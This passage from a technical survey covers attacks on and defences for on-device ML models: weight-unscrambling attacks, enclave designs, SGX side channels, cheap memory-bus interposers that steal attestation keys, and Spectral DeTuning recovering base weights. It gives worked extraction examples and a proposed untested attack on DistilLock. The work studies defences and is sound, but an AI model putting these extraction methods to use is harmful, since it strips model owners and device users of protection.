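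Defences that never change their key, such as TransLinkGuard and TSQP, are still vulnerable because ArrowRevelio needs only one scrambled version of each matrix. A weaker mask might escape ArrowRevelio, which relies on the mask standing out from the weights, but it would also change the columns' directions less and so help ArrowMatch. Both attacks may fail at some mask strength, but a second version under a new key would still let the attacker subtract the weights as above.

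When an enclave masks a layer's inputs, as in TEESlice, it should use a new, fully random mask each time. The masked input then reveals nothing about the original, so collecting more masked inputs doesn't help an attacker. The masks used on weights take little computation, but they leak some information every time.

### When the base is secret

All three attacks use a public base model to put the columns in the right order. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of using the wrong base by attacking a tuned GPT-2 with another GPT-2 model that had the same architecture but was pretrained separately. ArrowRevelio matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.83% on a task with two possible answers. These attacks therefore threaten a company that has tuned a public model much more than one that has kept its own base model secret.

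Secrecy wouldn't stop the early steps of Collapse, which compare scrambled versions of the weights with one another, so an attacker could still remove the changing low-rank masks. The columns of every matrix would still be in an unknown order and at unknown lengths. Whether an attacker could turn these matrices into a working model is an open question.

CoreGuard is designed for this kind of owner. It is meant to stop people from reusing a proprietary model without permission, so it has to protect the general abilities the model gained in pretraining as well as the changes from tuning. Wang and colleagues left CoreGuard out of their tests because it scrambles weights in the same way as TransLinkGuard. That is reasonable when the base model is public, but their results don't show that CoreGuard fails when the base is secret.

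A thief who wants a general model will tune it for new tasks, so the test should measure how well the scrambled model learns them. Zhou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that scrambled weights are a worse starting point than the public base. When they trained copies directly from TransLinkGuard's scrambled weights, without trying to unscramble them, accuracy averaged 41.04%, compared with 62.51% from the public base. But those copies had at most 1% of the original training data, and a competitor hoping to avoid the cost of pretraining could afford far more.

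CoreGuard uses one column order throughout the model, which may be another weakness because each layer may provide more clues to that order. The protection also depends on the company never having released an unscrambled earlier version from which the new one was tuned. If it has, a thief can use the old version as the base and match the columns by direction.

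## Does an enclave hold when the attacker can open the device?

Partitioning and scrambling both leave weights on a processor that the device's owner can read. The alternative is to keep the whole model, including a proprietary base, inside the enclave along with the fast processor. Two recent designs do this on ordinary Arm chips at close to normal speed. Both assume the attacker uses only software, so they don't show whether the enclave holds against an owner who physically tampers with the hardware.

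### Bringing the accelerator inside

TrustZone divides a device into a secure world for the enclave and a normal world for the operating system and apps. The secure world typically has only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory and no accelerator, according to *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, measured the delays when a developer simply puts a language model in an enclave. With 8-bit weights, Llama 3 8B needs about 8 gigabytes, too much for a phone to set aside permanently. On an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small board with an Arm processor and an NPU, starting the software, claiming memory, and reading and decrypting the weights added 11.6 seconds to each request. The main processor then took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt.

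Because the layers run in a fixed order, TZ-LLM can prepare later layers while the chip computes the current one, which hides most of the first delay. It claims memory for the later layers, reads their encrypted weights from storage and decrypts them. Afterwards it releases the memory in reverse order, so the early layers may still be in memory for the next request. The reverse order also keeps the protected memory in one unbroken block, which TrustZone requires.

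To shorten the second delay, TZ-LLM uses the NPU, which processes Llama's prompts 12.5 times as fast as the main processor. The NPU's driver (the program that controls it) has about 60,000 lines of code, any of which could contain a flaw, so TZ-LLM leaves it in the normal world to schedule jobs and adds about 1,000 lines to the secure world to run the protected ones. To take over the NPU, the secure world first blocks the operating system from the NPU's controls, then waits for any running job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read secure memory. If it gave the NPU access first, a job that the attacker had already started could copy the weights out.

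The table shows TZ-LLM's speed on four language models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights.

| Compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| An enclave without the NPU or overlapped loading | 76.1% to 90.9% shorter | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |
| An unprotected model loaded from storage | 5.2% to 28.3% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | 8.1% to 21.2% longer on two of three benchmarks | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |

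On the third benchmark, Wang and colleagues report an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times compared with a model already in memory, because the short prompts need too little computation to hide the loading time. Keeping some weights in secure memory between requests reduces this overhead. The design suits models that use all their weights for every token, since TZ-LLM loads every weight even if a model uses only some of them.

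ASGARD avoids TrustZone's limits by running the model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A small program called the hypervisor, which has more privileges than the device's main operating system, controls which memory that system and the virtual machine can each read. Because the virtual machine runs ordinary Linux, it can use the NPU maker's driver unchanged.

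The hypervisor has to control the NPU as well, since the NPU reads memory without going through the main processor. Each component that reads memory this way has a unit called an IOMMU, which translates the addresses the component requests. The hypervisor puts the virtual machine's memory into the NPU's translation table and leaves it out of every other component's table, so an attacker can't use another component to fetch the weights. When control of the NPU changes, the hypervisor resets the NPU to wipe leftover data. The virtual machine won't start if the device's owner has removed the manufacturer's lock on the start-up software.

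Moon and colleagues describe ASGARD's overhead as negligible in general. In the best case, an object detector ran 1.36% faster with ASGARD's protection than without it, after they rearranged the work so that the virtual machine returned control to the operating system twice per run instead of 13 times.

Each design's security is supported by its designers' own analysis, and both analyses exclude side channels and physical attacks. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not enforce memory encryption, and they leave that problem to future hardware.

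### Reading weights from the path a program takes

An enclave can also leak weights without anyone opening the device. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025), Spielman, Oswald and colleagues recovered weights from a network inside Intel's SGX enclave using only control of the operating system. They didn't need to see the network's outputs.

The operating system can't read an SGX enclave's memory, but it still manages that memory in blocks called pages. An attacker can interrupt the enclave after every instruction and see which page the instruction used. This can reveal which branch of an "if" statement the enclave took. Many activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, call the exponential function, which in SGX's own library has separate branches for inputs of different sizes.

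Suppose a neuron with weight w and offset b passes wx + b to this function, and the branch changes at about 0.35 and again at about 88.72. The attacker sets the network's other inputs to zero, varies x, and finds that the branch changes at x = 0.05 and x = 44.235. This gives two equations:

0.05w + b = 0.35

44.235w + b = 88.72

Subtracting the first from the second gives 44.185w = 88.37, so w = 2 and b = 0.25.

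Each query can halve the range that contains a branch point, so 20 queries can narrow the range by a factor of about a million. Spielman and colleagues attacked a network with 11 inputs. After an initial calibration, they needed about 20 queries per input for each weight to recover all the first layer's weights and offsets with an average error below 1%. With 55 queries, the values were accurate to more than five decimal places.

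They recovered deeper layers only partly. The attacker can't set a deeper layer's inputs directly, and a sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1, which may be too narrow a range to push the next layer past a branch point. The network was also tiny, with only 11 inputs. But Spielman and colleagues found similar branches in widely used machine-learning libraries, and language models use several functions based on the exponential.

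The fix is to write these functions so that they run the same instructions and access the same memory for every input, as careful cryptographic libraries already do. For example, a program can calculate both branches and select the right result with arithmetic. Developers also have to check the compiled program, because a compiler can turn such code back into branches. Intel leaves this work to the enclave's developers.

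SGX gives the attacker an unusually exact view. On TrustZone, researchers have observed which parts of the processor's cache (its small, fast memory) the secure world uses, according to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024). These measurements are much noisier than those on SGX, but the same fix would help.

### What memory encryption adds

An enclave's access checks happen inside the processor, so they don't protect unencrypted weights in main memory from an attacker who opens the device. *T-Edge* (2024), which describes an enclave system for small devices, lists three remedies: an encryption engine in the memory controller, encryption in software, or working from memory on the processor chip. The last is impractical for a model of several hundred megabytes.

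With encryption, a probe on the wires sees only scrambled data. How much this hides depends on the method. Current server enclaves use deterministic encryption, which calculates

C = E(K, a, m)

where m is a block of data, a its address, K a secret key and C the encrypted block. The same data at the same address always produces the same C. If the attacker knows that the program stored a zero when a certain C appeared, then every later appearance of that C at that address also means zero. The attacker can build up a dictionary in this way without learning the key.

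Weights are poor targets for such a dictionary. These chips encrypt data in 16-byte blocks, and a block of sixteen 8-bit weights has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A network's intermediate results may be easier targets, because ReLU produces many zeros. If a block of 16 zeros recurred at one address, the attacker could tell when 16 neurons all output zero. This is an inference from how the encryption works, not a published attack on a model.

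Encryption alone also doesn't show whether a block is up to date. An attacker who can write to memory could reset a query counter stored there by putting back an older encrypted block. A check that only detects altered data wouldn't catch this, because the old block is genuine. The processor needs a freshness check, which confirms that a block is the latest version.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers used stronger encryption that changed with every write, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that it resisted attacks of this kind. But Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel switched to the weaker method to raise encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Even Apple's compressed base model, at 750 megabytes, would not have fitted in the older version's 512.

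### Three cheap attacks on servers

An attacker needs to reach the wires between processor and memory to exploit these weaknesses. Lee, Jung and colleagues did this in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020). They recorded memory addresses, which the enclave left unencrypted, and learned from them which parts of memory a program used. Chuang and colleagues say that earlier work put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000.

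In 2025, researchers published three attacks that cost far less. All of them use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the first, Battering RAM. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes the second, WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue. Some of them then extended it to newer memory in the third attack, TEE.fail.

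| Attack | Memory type | Enclaves attacked | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Readable contents of SGX memory; broken attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

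(TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.)

Battering RAM actively interferes with memory. Its interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, its designers told The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or replay old data.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, without changing it. TEE.fail observes the traffic while the processor signs a message with a secret key. The signing program first fills a table with calculated values, then looks up entries according to the bits of a secret number. Because the encryption is deterministic, each entry has the same ciphertext when the program writes it and when it reads it back. The attacker matches these ciphertexts to find which entries the program used, which reveals the secret number and, from it, the key. TEE.fail recovered the key from a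 single signature. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the machine's owner already has, to place the relevant data on the memory module with the interposer.

None of the three attacks was designed to steal a neural network. The main danger to a model is a stolen attestation key. In attestation, a chip uses this key to sign a statement that it is running a particular program in a genuine enclave. A company can demand this statement before it sends a model, as ASGARD does. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false statements for programs that had no protection. A company that trusted such a statement would send its weights to the attacker.

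Enclaves on GPUs inherit this weakness. According to SecurityWeek, Nvidia's system relies on the protected virtual machine on the main processor. Chuang and colleagues passed the attestation check by reusing a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer, while their own programs, including a front end for a language model, ran without any enclave.

The chip makers don't dispute the results, but they consider physical attacks of this type out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no fix. Intel had already stated that its server encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against someone with physical access. It recommends an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors, which helps against redirected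 addresses like those in Battering RAM. The encryption remains deterministic in this mode, so the mode wouldn't stop an attacker who only reads memory traffic. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) disagrees with the chip makers, arguing that enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the encryption on existing chips. The researchers' main alternative is to check that a server is in a trusted data centre. This may work for cloud customers, but a phone or a car is by design in the hands of someone the model's owner doesn't trust.

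Attackers can also obtain enclave keys without an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret from which an older AMD server chip derives its attestation keys.

### Phones, laptops and small boards

These three attacks targeted server chips, so they don't show that anyone can read a model from a phone. An interposer fits in a server's memory slot because the memory comes in removable modules, but a phone's memory is usually soldered to the board or stacked on top of the processor, where the wires are much harder to reach. But an attacker who does reach the wires of a TrustZone device may find the data unencrypted. When Wang and colleagues wrote, the kind of protected virtual machines used on servers were not available on mobile devices.

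The closest test on a small device is still the cold-boot attack by Won and colleagues, which recovered usable models from a chilled Raspberry Pi. When every customer shares the same model, recovering it from one device exposes it for all of them. *T-Edge* argues that cold-boot attacks do limited damage because they usually expose one application on one device, but this applies to secrets such as a user's password, not to a shared model.

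Keeping secrets on the processor chip makes a cold-boot attack harder but doesn't fully protect them. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026), a paper on smart homes, describes UntrustZone, an attack that recovers credentials from on-chip memory that TrustZone protects. The paper also reports that researchers extracted the full flash contents of two ESP32 chips, which are common in household devices, although the maker had advertised them as resistant.

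Some flash chips contain a replay-protected counter that can only go up, and the processor uses it as a freshness check to detect old data. *Hello Again* (2026) describes an interposer for the flash chip of a Framework Laptop 13, built to get around this protection and guess a Windows PIN by brute force. Some flash chips leaked the secret key that authenticates the counter. A second weakness, in how AMD's system used the counter, could be exploited even if the flash chip had no flaw. A query limit for a model would need a similar counter, so an owner who opened the device might be able to reset it.

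Attackers can also use voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs the chip's power supply so that the processor skips an instruction or calculates a wrong result. If the skipped instruction was the one that rejects unsigned start-up software, the attacker could run a program with enough privileges to read the weights. This matters for both TZ-LLM and ASGARD, which rely on the device checking its software at start-up. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) lists lasers, electromagnetic pulses and misuse of a chip's own voltage and frequency controls as other ways to cause faults.

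*Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) reviews faults of this kind in phone enclaves. According to the survey of CPU and GPU enclaves, a researcher used Rowhammer to gain access to secure memory and RSA keys in TrustZone. Nobody appears to have published a glitch that extracted a neural network from a phone or a car. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that glitching generally demands more of an attacker than reading memory does. An attacker may well try reading the memory first for that reason.

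### Locking a model to one device

An owner can try to make stolen weights useless on other devices. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) proposes deriving a key from the physical behaviour of a device, called its fingerprint. The developer uses the key to transform the weights, and the device reverses the transformation when it runs the model.

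One of Clifford and colleagues' fingerprints counts the clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. It identifies the type of chip but not the individual device, so Nvidia's RTX 3090 and RTX A6000, which use the same chip, gave the same result. The fingerprint has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, so an attacker who could test one per second would try them all in about 12 days. The researchers suggest combining several fingerprints to make guessing harder.

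A stronger fingerprint uses the memory cells on a chip. Tiny manufacturing differences make each cell tend towards 0 or 1 when the chip powers up. The pattern is specific to one chip and long enough to supply a key for ordinary AES encryption. Clifford and colleagues judge this encryption infeasible to reverse for someone who has only the encrypted model.

They also propose softer locks, which let the model run on other hardware but make it slow or inaccurate there. For one of these, the developer trains the model to minimise

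L(p₁) + λ(ε − L(p₂))²

where L is the model's loss, p₁ is the share of weights that the authorised hardware sets to zero to save work, p₂ is a different share, λ controls the balance between the two terms, and ε is a deliberately high loss. The training makes the model accurate at p₁ and poor at p₂. Removing such a lock costs about as much as fine-tuning the model, which a competitor could easily afford.

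Every lock of this kind has to restore the weights on the authorised device. If it restores them in ordinary memory, a software attacker can copy them, as with encrypted app files. An attacker could also run the fingerprinting program on the device to obtain the key. Clifford and colleagues therefore exclude from their threat model anyone who has the authorised hardware, and say that none of their methods provides security on its own. A lock can stop people from passing around a file taken from an app store or a server. Stopping the device's owner would require keeping the fingerprint and the restored weights in an enclave, and the lock would then be only as strong as the enclave.

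### Which attackers the tests covered

In the table, "excluded" means the designers ruled the attacker out, and "not tested" means none of the studies discussed so far tried it.

| Defence | Attacker controls the software | Attacker measures power or emissions | Attacker opens the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted model file | Failed for 19 of 21 models | Not tested | Failed on a Raspberry Pi |
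| Whole model in SGX | First layer of a small network leaked | Not tested | Server enclaves leaked memory and keys; no test on a model |
| TZ-LLM | Designers' analysis | Excluded | Excluded |
| ASGARD | Designers' analysis | Excluded | Excluded |
| TEESlice | Close to a full enclave | Excluded | Excluded |
| AegisGuard and TensorShield | Held in the designers' own tests | Not tested | Not tested |
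| Scrambled weights (ArrowCloak, LoRO, TransLinkGuard, TSQP) | Failed when the base was public | Not tested | Not tested |
| Randomly chosen layer versions on the Edge TPU | Not tested | Leak below the usual threshold for most of the network | Not tested |
| Locking to a device fingerprint | Excluded on the authorised device | Excluded | Excluded |

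## Can a device tune a model without its owner giving the model away?

The defences described so far protect a finished model while it runs. Some owners also want customers to adapt a proprietary base model on their own devices, using private data that never leaves those devices. This is harder to protect because training a model requires more information about it than running it does.

### Why tuning needs the model

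A layer with base matrix W and LoRA adapter A and B calculates Y = XW + α(XA)B. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. To update the adapter, the device calculates

gradient for A = αXᵀGBᵀ

gradient for B = α(XA)ᵀG

Neither formula contains W. But the device can find G only by starting from the error at the last layer and working backwards, and each layer passes back

G(W + αAB)ᵀ

So the device uses the base weights twice for every training example, although tuning never changes them.

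Hiding the base in an enclave would not protect it if the enclave released gradients. In the small network from the discussion of exact extraction, y = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 4) + 1, an attacker who sees only the outputs has to search for the inputs where the slope changes. The gradient of y with respect to the inputs is (6, −3) wherever the neuron is on, so a single query there reveals the ratio of the two weights. In a large network each gradient mixes the effects of many neurons, but it still reveals far more than a label.

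### A weaker stand-in

One solution is to train against a shortened version of the model. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) splits a model into its first few layers, its last few layers and the long middle. The owner sends the user the first and last layers and a shortened middle called the emulator. The user trains only the first and last layers, using the emulator to compute approximate gradients. The user then returns the trained layers, and the owner fits them around the full middle.

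To make the emulator, the owner removes layers at regular intervals. An owner with enough computing power then trains the remaining layers to imitate the full middle, by minimising

average of ‖E*(x) − E(x)‖²

where E is the full middle, E* is the emulator and x is what the early layers pass to it.

The stand-in (the end layers plus the emulator) must supply useful gradients but perform poorly enough that the user still wants the full model. The table shows average accuracy over eight question-answering tasks for the language models and over six image datasets for the last two models.

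| Model | Full model, untuned | Tuned stand-in | Full model with the returned layers | Full model, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 41.9% | 45.4% | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| OPT-1.3B | 42.5% | 46.6% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| OPT-6.7B | 48.5% | 35.6% | 53.0% | Not tested |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.0% | 42.0% | 52.1% | Not tested |
| EVA (images) | Not tested | 96.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| CLIP (images) | Not tested | 95.3% | 95.7% | 96.0% |

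The returned layers improved all four language models. But for the two smaller ones, the stand-in the user already had was better than the owner's untuned model and only two to three percentage points behind the finished one. For the image models, the stand-in and the finished model differed by less than half a point, so a user would have little reason to return anything.

The two larger models have much wider gaps partly because Xiao and colleagues lacked the resources to train their emulators. For GPT2-XL, they measured the effect of that training using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Training lowered the finished model's perplexity from 19.69 to 14.94 and the emulator's from 30.48 to 17.64, so the gap between them shrank from 10.8 to 2.7. Making the emulator by removing small weights or storing weights with fewer bits left no significant gap, as expected, since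 developers use these methods to shrink models without harming them.

Later designs try to make the stand-in worse without spoiling its gradients. The early design *CRaSh* (2023) repeats some of the remaining layers in place of the missing ones. *ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) finds out which layers matter by repeatedly replacing half of them with small substitute networks. If the loss is lower than average, the layers that stayed in place get a higher importance score. The stand-in keeps the most important layers and uses substitutes for the rest. It also keeps only the strongest directions of some weight matrices, which worsens its answers more than its gradients.

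Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, express the compromise as a quantity to minimise:

|∇ℓ(ŵ) − ∇ℓ(w)| − λ(ℓ(ŵ) − ℓ(w))

Here w stands for the original weights, ŵ for the compressed ones, ℓ for the loss and ∇ℓ for its gradient. The first term keeps the gradients similar, and the second favours a stand-in that makes more errors. A larger λ makes the second term count for more.

These designs use a gap in performance to measure the owner's privacy, but a stand-in can perform badly and still give away most of the model. For OPT-6.7B, the user received the four end layers and 18 of the 28 middle layers, all with their original weights. That stand-in scored far below the untuned model, yet it contained 22 of the 32 layers that the owner wanted to protect. A competitor could insert ten new layers and train them, which might cost much less than pretraining a whole model. Xiao and colleagues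 acknowledge that they have not ruled out such leaks, and they leave attempts to reconstruct the full model to future work.

Offsite-Tuning also leaves the finished model with the owner. If the owner runs it on a server, the user still has to send private inputs there. If the owner ships it to the device, it needs the same protection as any other model there.

### A teacher inside an enclave

Mohanty, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *DistilLock*, avoid sending gradients through the base at all. The base stays on the user's device as a teacher, and the user trains a smaller student model on its answers. The student minimises

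L = a·CE(y, q_S) + b·KL(q_T, q_S)

where q_T and q_S are the teacher's and student's predictions. CE measures the student's errors against the correct answer y, KL measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's, and a and b set the balance. The user keeps the student, and the software is supposed to delete the teacher afterwards.

Running the whole teacher in an enclave would be slow, so DistilLock scrambles its weights and runs them on the GPU. It uses one secret order π for the numbers that pass between layers. If x is a layer's true input and W its weight matrix, the GPU receives x′ = xπ and W′ = πᵀW, and calculates

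x′W′ = xππᵀW = xW

The last matrix in each block puts its results back into the secret order for the next block, so the enclave is needed only once, to turn the user's tokens into scrambled lists of numbers. It did 0.44% of the arithmetic for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.11% for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

Mohanty and colleagues simulated the theft of four language models, each on eight tasks. The table gives the average accuracy of the thief's copy relative to that of a copy that started from random weights.

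| What the thief started from | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 |
| DistilLock's scrambled weights | 0.98 |
| Everything except the first layer (Serdab) | 1.09 |
| Everything except the last layers (DarkneTZ) | 1.41 |
| ShadowNet's weights after unscrambling | 1.58 |
| The complete model | 1.69 |

The attackers in this experiment were weak because each had only 1,000 labelled examples per task and none used the teacher's answers. Even Serdab looks fairly safe by this test, although it failed badly when attackers could fill in the hidden layers from a public model. The experiment also included no attempt to unscramble DistilLock's weights.

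The published equations suggest that a thief doesn't need to guess the secret order of the columns. Mohanty and colleagues argue that guessing is hopeless, because d columns have d! possible orders. But the enclave gives the GPU the same scrambled list of numbers each time a given token appears, and the scrambled model needs nothing else from the enclave to run correctly. A user who recorded the list for every token could look the lists up instead of asking the enclave. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which would fit into 250 prompts of 512 tokens. The result would be a working copy of the teacher with its columns in a different order. Nobody appears to have tested this. A design like TransLinkGuard, which returns to the enclave at every block, would prevent this but be slower.

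Even with a perfect enclave, the user could still copy the teacher through its answers, because distillation is the same process as training a surrogate, but with the owner's permission. DistilLock makes the teacher useless to unauthorised users, and in tests a student trained on its scrambled output got worse. However, DistilLock does not limit authorised users, who get the full probabilities and can choose the prompts and the size of the student.

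Time is the main obstacle. At 1,000 tokens a second, a device would produce the teacher's predictions for 86 million tokens a day and would need more than 440 years to process the 14 trillion tokens Apple used for pretraining. A thief who wants only the teacher's skill at one task, and who starts from a good public model, could need a tiny fraction of that time.

### Training shared among many devices

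In federated learning, many devices train one model together without pooling their data. A server sends the model to each device (a client), each client trains it on local data, and the server averages the changed weights and sends out the result for another round. Xiao and colleagues point out that every client has a copy of the entire model. A client can therefore steal the model by copying the weights, unless a defence hides them.

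The available extraction experiments concern an attacker with less access. Ahamed, Roy and colleagues trained image classifiers with five or ten clients, then attacked the finished models as an outside customer would, by sending queries (*Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack*, 2025). The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet classifier for CIFAR-10 and of copies made with 25,000 queries.

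| How the victim was trained | Victim | Copy trained from scratch | Copy from a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one computer | 76.22% | 68.36% | 75.77% |
| By 5 clients | 81.05% | 68.07% | 75.61% |
| By 10 clients | 82.39% | 68.94% | 76.12% |

Federated training made almost no difference to the copies. Starting from a pretrained model added about seven percentage points, which agrees with the earlier findings on public bases. Ahamed and colleagues' conclusion that the best copy nearly matched its victim is true only of the victim trained on one computer; the copy of the ten-client model was six points behind. The attacker's pictures also came from the same dataset as the victim's training pictures, an advantage few real attackers would have.

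Several research groups have combined federated learning with Offsite-Tuning, so that each client holds a stand-in instead of the full model. The stand-in has the weaknesses described above.

### What several tuned copies reveal

An owner might keep the base model private, tune it for different customers with LoRA, merge each adapter into the weights, and ship only the merged models. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that someone who collects a few of these models can calculate the base model's weights.

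Suppose the base model contains the weights 5, 6 and 7, and each customer's tuning changed only one of them. The three customers' tuned copies are (7, 6, 7), (5, 9, 7) and (5, 6, 11). For each weight, at least two of the three copies have the same value, so the original must be (5, 6, 7). With only the first two copies, nobody could tell whether the first weight was originally 7 or 5.

Real tuning changes every weight, but a LoRA adapter of rank r does so along only r directions. The attacker knows the merged matrices W′₁ to W′ₙ, where

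W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, and each Mᵢ has rank at most r

and wants the shared matrix W. The attack, called Spectral DeTuning, begins with the average of all the copies as its estimate W*. It then alternates between two calculations:

Mᵢ = the r strongest directions of (W′ᵢ − W*)

W* = average of (W′ᵢ − Mᵢ)

The first step uses singular value decomposition to estimate what tuning added to each copy. The second step subtracts those estimates from the copies and averages the results. The attack works better if it starts with a rank lower than r and raises it gradually.

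The attacker can also work out the adapters' ranks from the copies. Subtracting one copy from another cancels the base and leaves Mᵢ − Mⱼ, whose rank is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. Comparing many pairs gave the right ranks in every test. If one copy comes from a different base, its difference from the others has full rank, so the attacker can identify and discard that copy.

The table shows the typical error in a weight, first for someone who simply uses one tuned copy as the base and then after the attack. (The errors are square roots of the averages that Horwitz and colleagues report.)

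| Model | Copies used | Error using one tuned copy | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 5 | 0.005 | 0.00000001 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 0.0003 | 0.000000001 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned to follow instructions | 12 | 0.00005 | 0.000000006 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned on preferred answers | 8 | 0.00001 | 0.00000000001 |

The attack needs no training data and never runs the model. It recovered Mistral-7B in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop GPUs. The Stable Diffusion copies came from a public website, so the method doesn't depend on adapters made in a laboratory. But Horwitz and colleagues did not attack models whose owners had tuned all the weights freely, and they expect that case to be harder.

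A thief who recovers the base model gets a cleaner starting point for new products and may also be able to attack scrambled models from the same family. The attacks on scrambled weights fail when the attacker doesn't know the base, but if a company has already shipped several merged models without protection, Spectral DeTuning could recover the base from them. If a device keeps the base and adapter in separate readable files, the thief can copy the base without Spectral DeTuning.

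### LoREnc: leaving out part of the base

*LoREnc* is a defence that removes the strongest directions from the base. Let L contain the top few directions of W. The device stores

W̃ = W − L

and the protected adapter supplies L together with the tuning:

B̃Ã = L + BA

The designers then split this enlarged adapter into two parts, one kept in ordinary storage and the other used as a key for the enclave. Adding everything together gives W + BA, the correct tuned weights. An attacker who collects only the stored parts of many adapters can look for the matrix they share, but the obvious shared matrix is now W̃, which lacks L.

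When the designers ran the Spectral DeTuning attack against Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack's error stayed high as they added more adapters. The error fell for two simpler versions of the defence, which used either a random key or a key taken from the adapter alone.

However, training repaired much of the damage. The designers measured this with a CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its description. The original model scored 0.267 and the protected one 0.118. Training on 10,000 examples raised the protected model's score to 0.211, and training on 100,000 raised it to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Removing 64 directions instead of 4 held the score to 0.187 but added 28% to the running time on a phone, compared with 0.2% for 4 directions. These timings cover one section of the model and don't appear to include the time spent moving data in and out of an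 enclave.

The protection also depends on keeping the restored weights secret. For each task the restored matrix is W + BA, which is the form of input Spectral DeTuning uses. A user with authorised adapters for five tasks who could read all five restored models could run the original attack on them.

### What the tuned weights reveal about the user

When a thief steals a phone, the base model's owner may lose nothing that other customers' phones don't already expose, but the person whose messages tuned the model may lose much more.

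The thief can test whether a particular record was in the training data, an attack called membership inference. In Zhang and colleagues' study of partitioned models, one such attack was right about 83% of the time on one tuned image classifier.

How much a thief learns from that depends on what the thief already suspects. Suppose the thief has 10,000 candidate records, of which 100 were in the training data, and the attack is equally accurate on both kinds. It would pick out about 83 of the 100 but also about 1,700 of the others, so fewer than 5% of the records it picked would have been in the training data. The same test is much more informative if the thief already thinks there is an even chance that one specific message was on the phone.

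A base that every phone shares makes the test easier. A thief who can read the base from another phone of the same model can compare the two versions on the same sentence:

score = loss under the base − loss under the tuned model

A common phrase has a low loss under both the base and tuned models, so its score is close to zero. If an unusual sentence has a loss of 6 under the base model and 2 under the tuned one, the model probably learned that sentence, or a very similar one, during tuning. Comparing the two losses removes most of the effect of how common the sentence is. This is an inference from how training works, not a measurement on a stolen phone.

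Some methods keep data on the device but send tuned weights elsewhere. Offsite-Tuning returns trained layers to the owner, and Mohanty and colleagues object that it gives no formal guarantee about what those layers reveal. Federated clients send their changed weights to a server after every round. Differentially private training would limit what the owner or a thief could learn from these weights, but would reduce accuracy somewhat.

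A passcode gives some protection here, though not against a customer who wants the base model. The phone can encrypt the personal weights with a key that depends on the passcode, but this does not help once malicious software is reading the memory of an unlocked phone.

### What researchers have not yet tested

No published study appears to have tested the known extraction attacks on a model tuned by a phone or similar device. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists attackers' aims before, during and after tuning, such as planting hidden behaviour and weakening a model's refusals, but does not include stealing the model.

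Everything known about such models therefore comes from models tuned on servers or desktop computers. Some of it should carry over with little change. An attacker can subtract a known base, or start a surrogate from it, wherever the tuning took place. Matching scrambled columns to the base should also work, since it relies on tuning changing the weights only slightly, and a phone training a small adapter on a few thousand messages is unlikely to change them much.

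How well Spectral DeTuning would work here is harder to predict. Horwitz and colleagues attacked sets of models that had all been tuned from the same starting weights, whereas a phone that tunes its model every night produces a series of versions, each tuned from the last. If all the versions changed the base along nearly the same directions, the attack might mistake part of the tuning for the base. Models copied from several users' phones would be closer to those in the published test.

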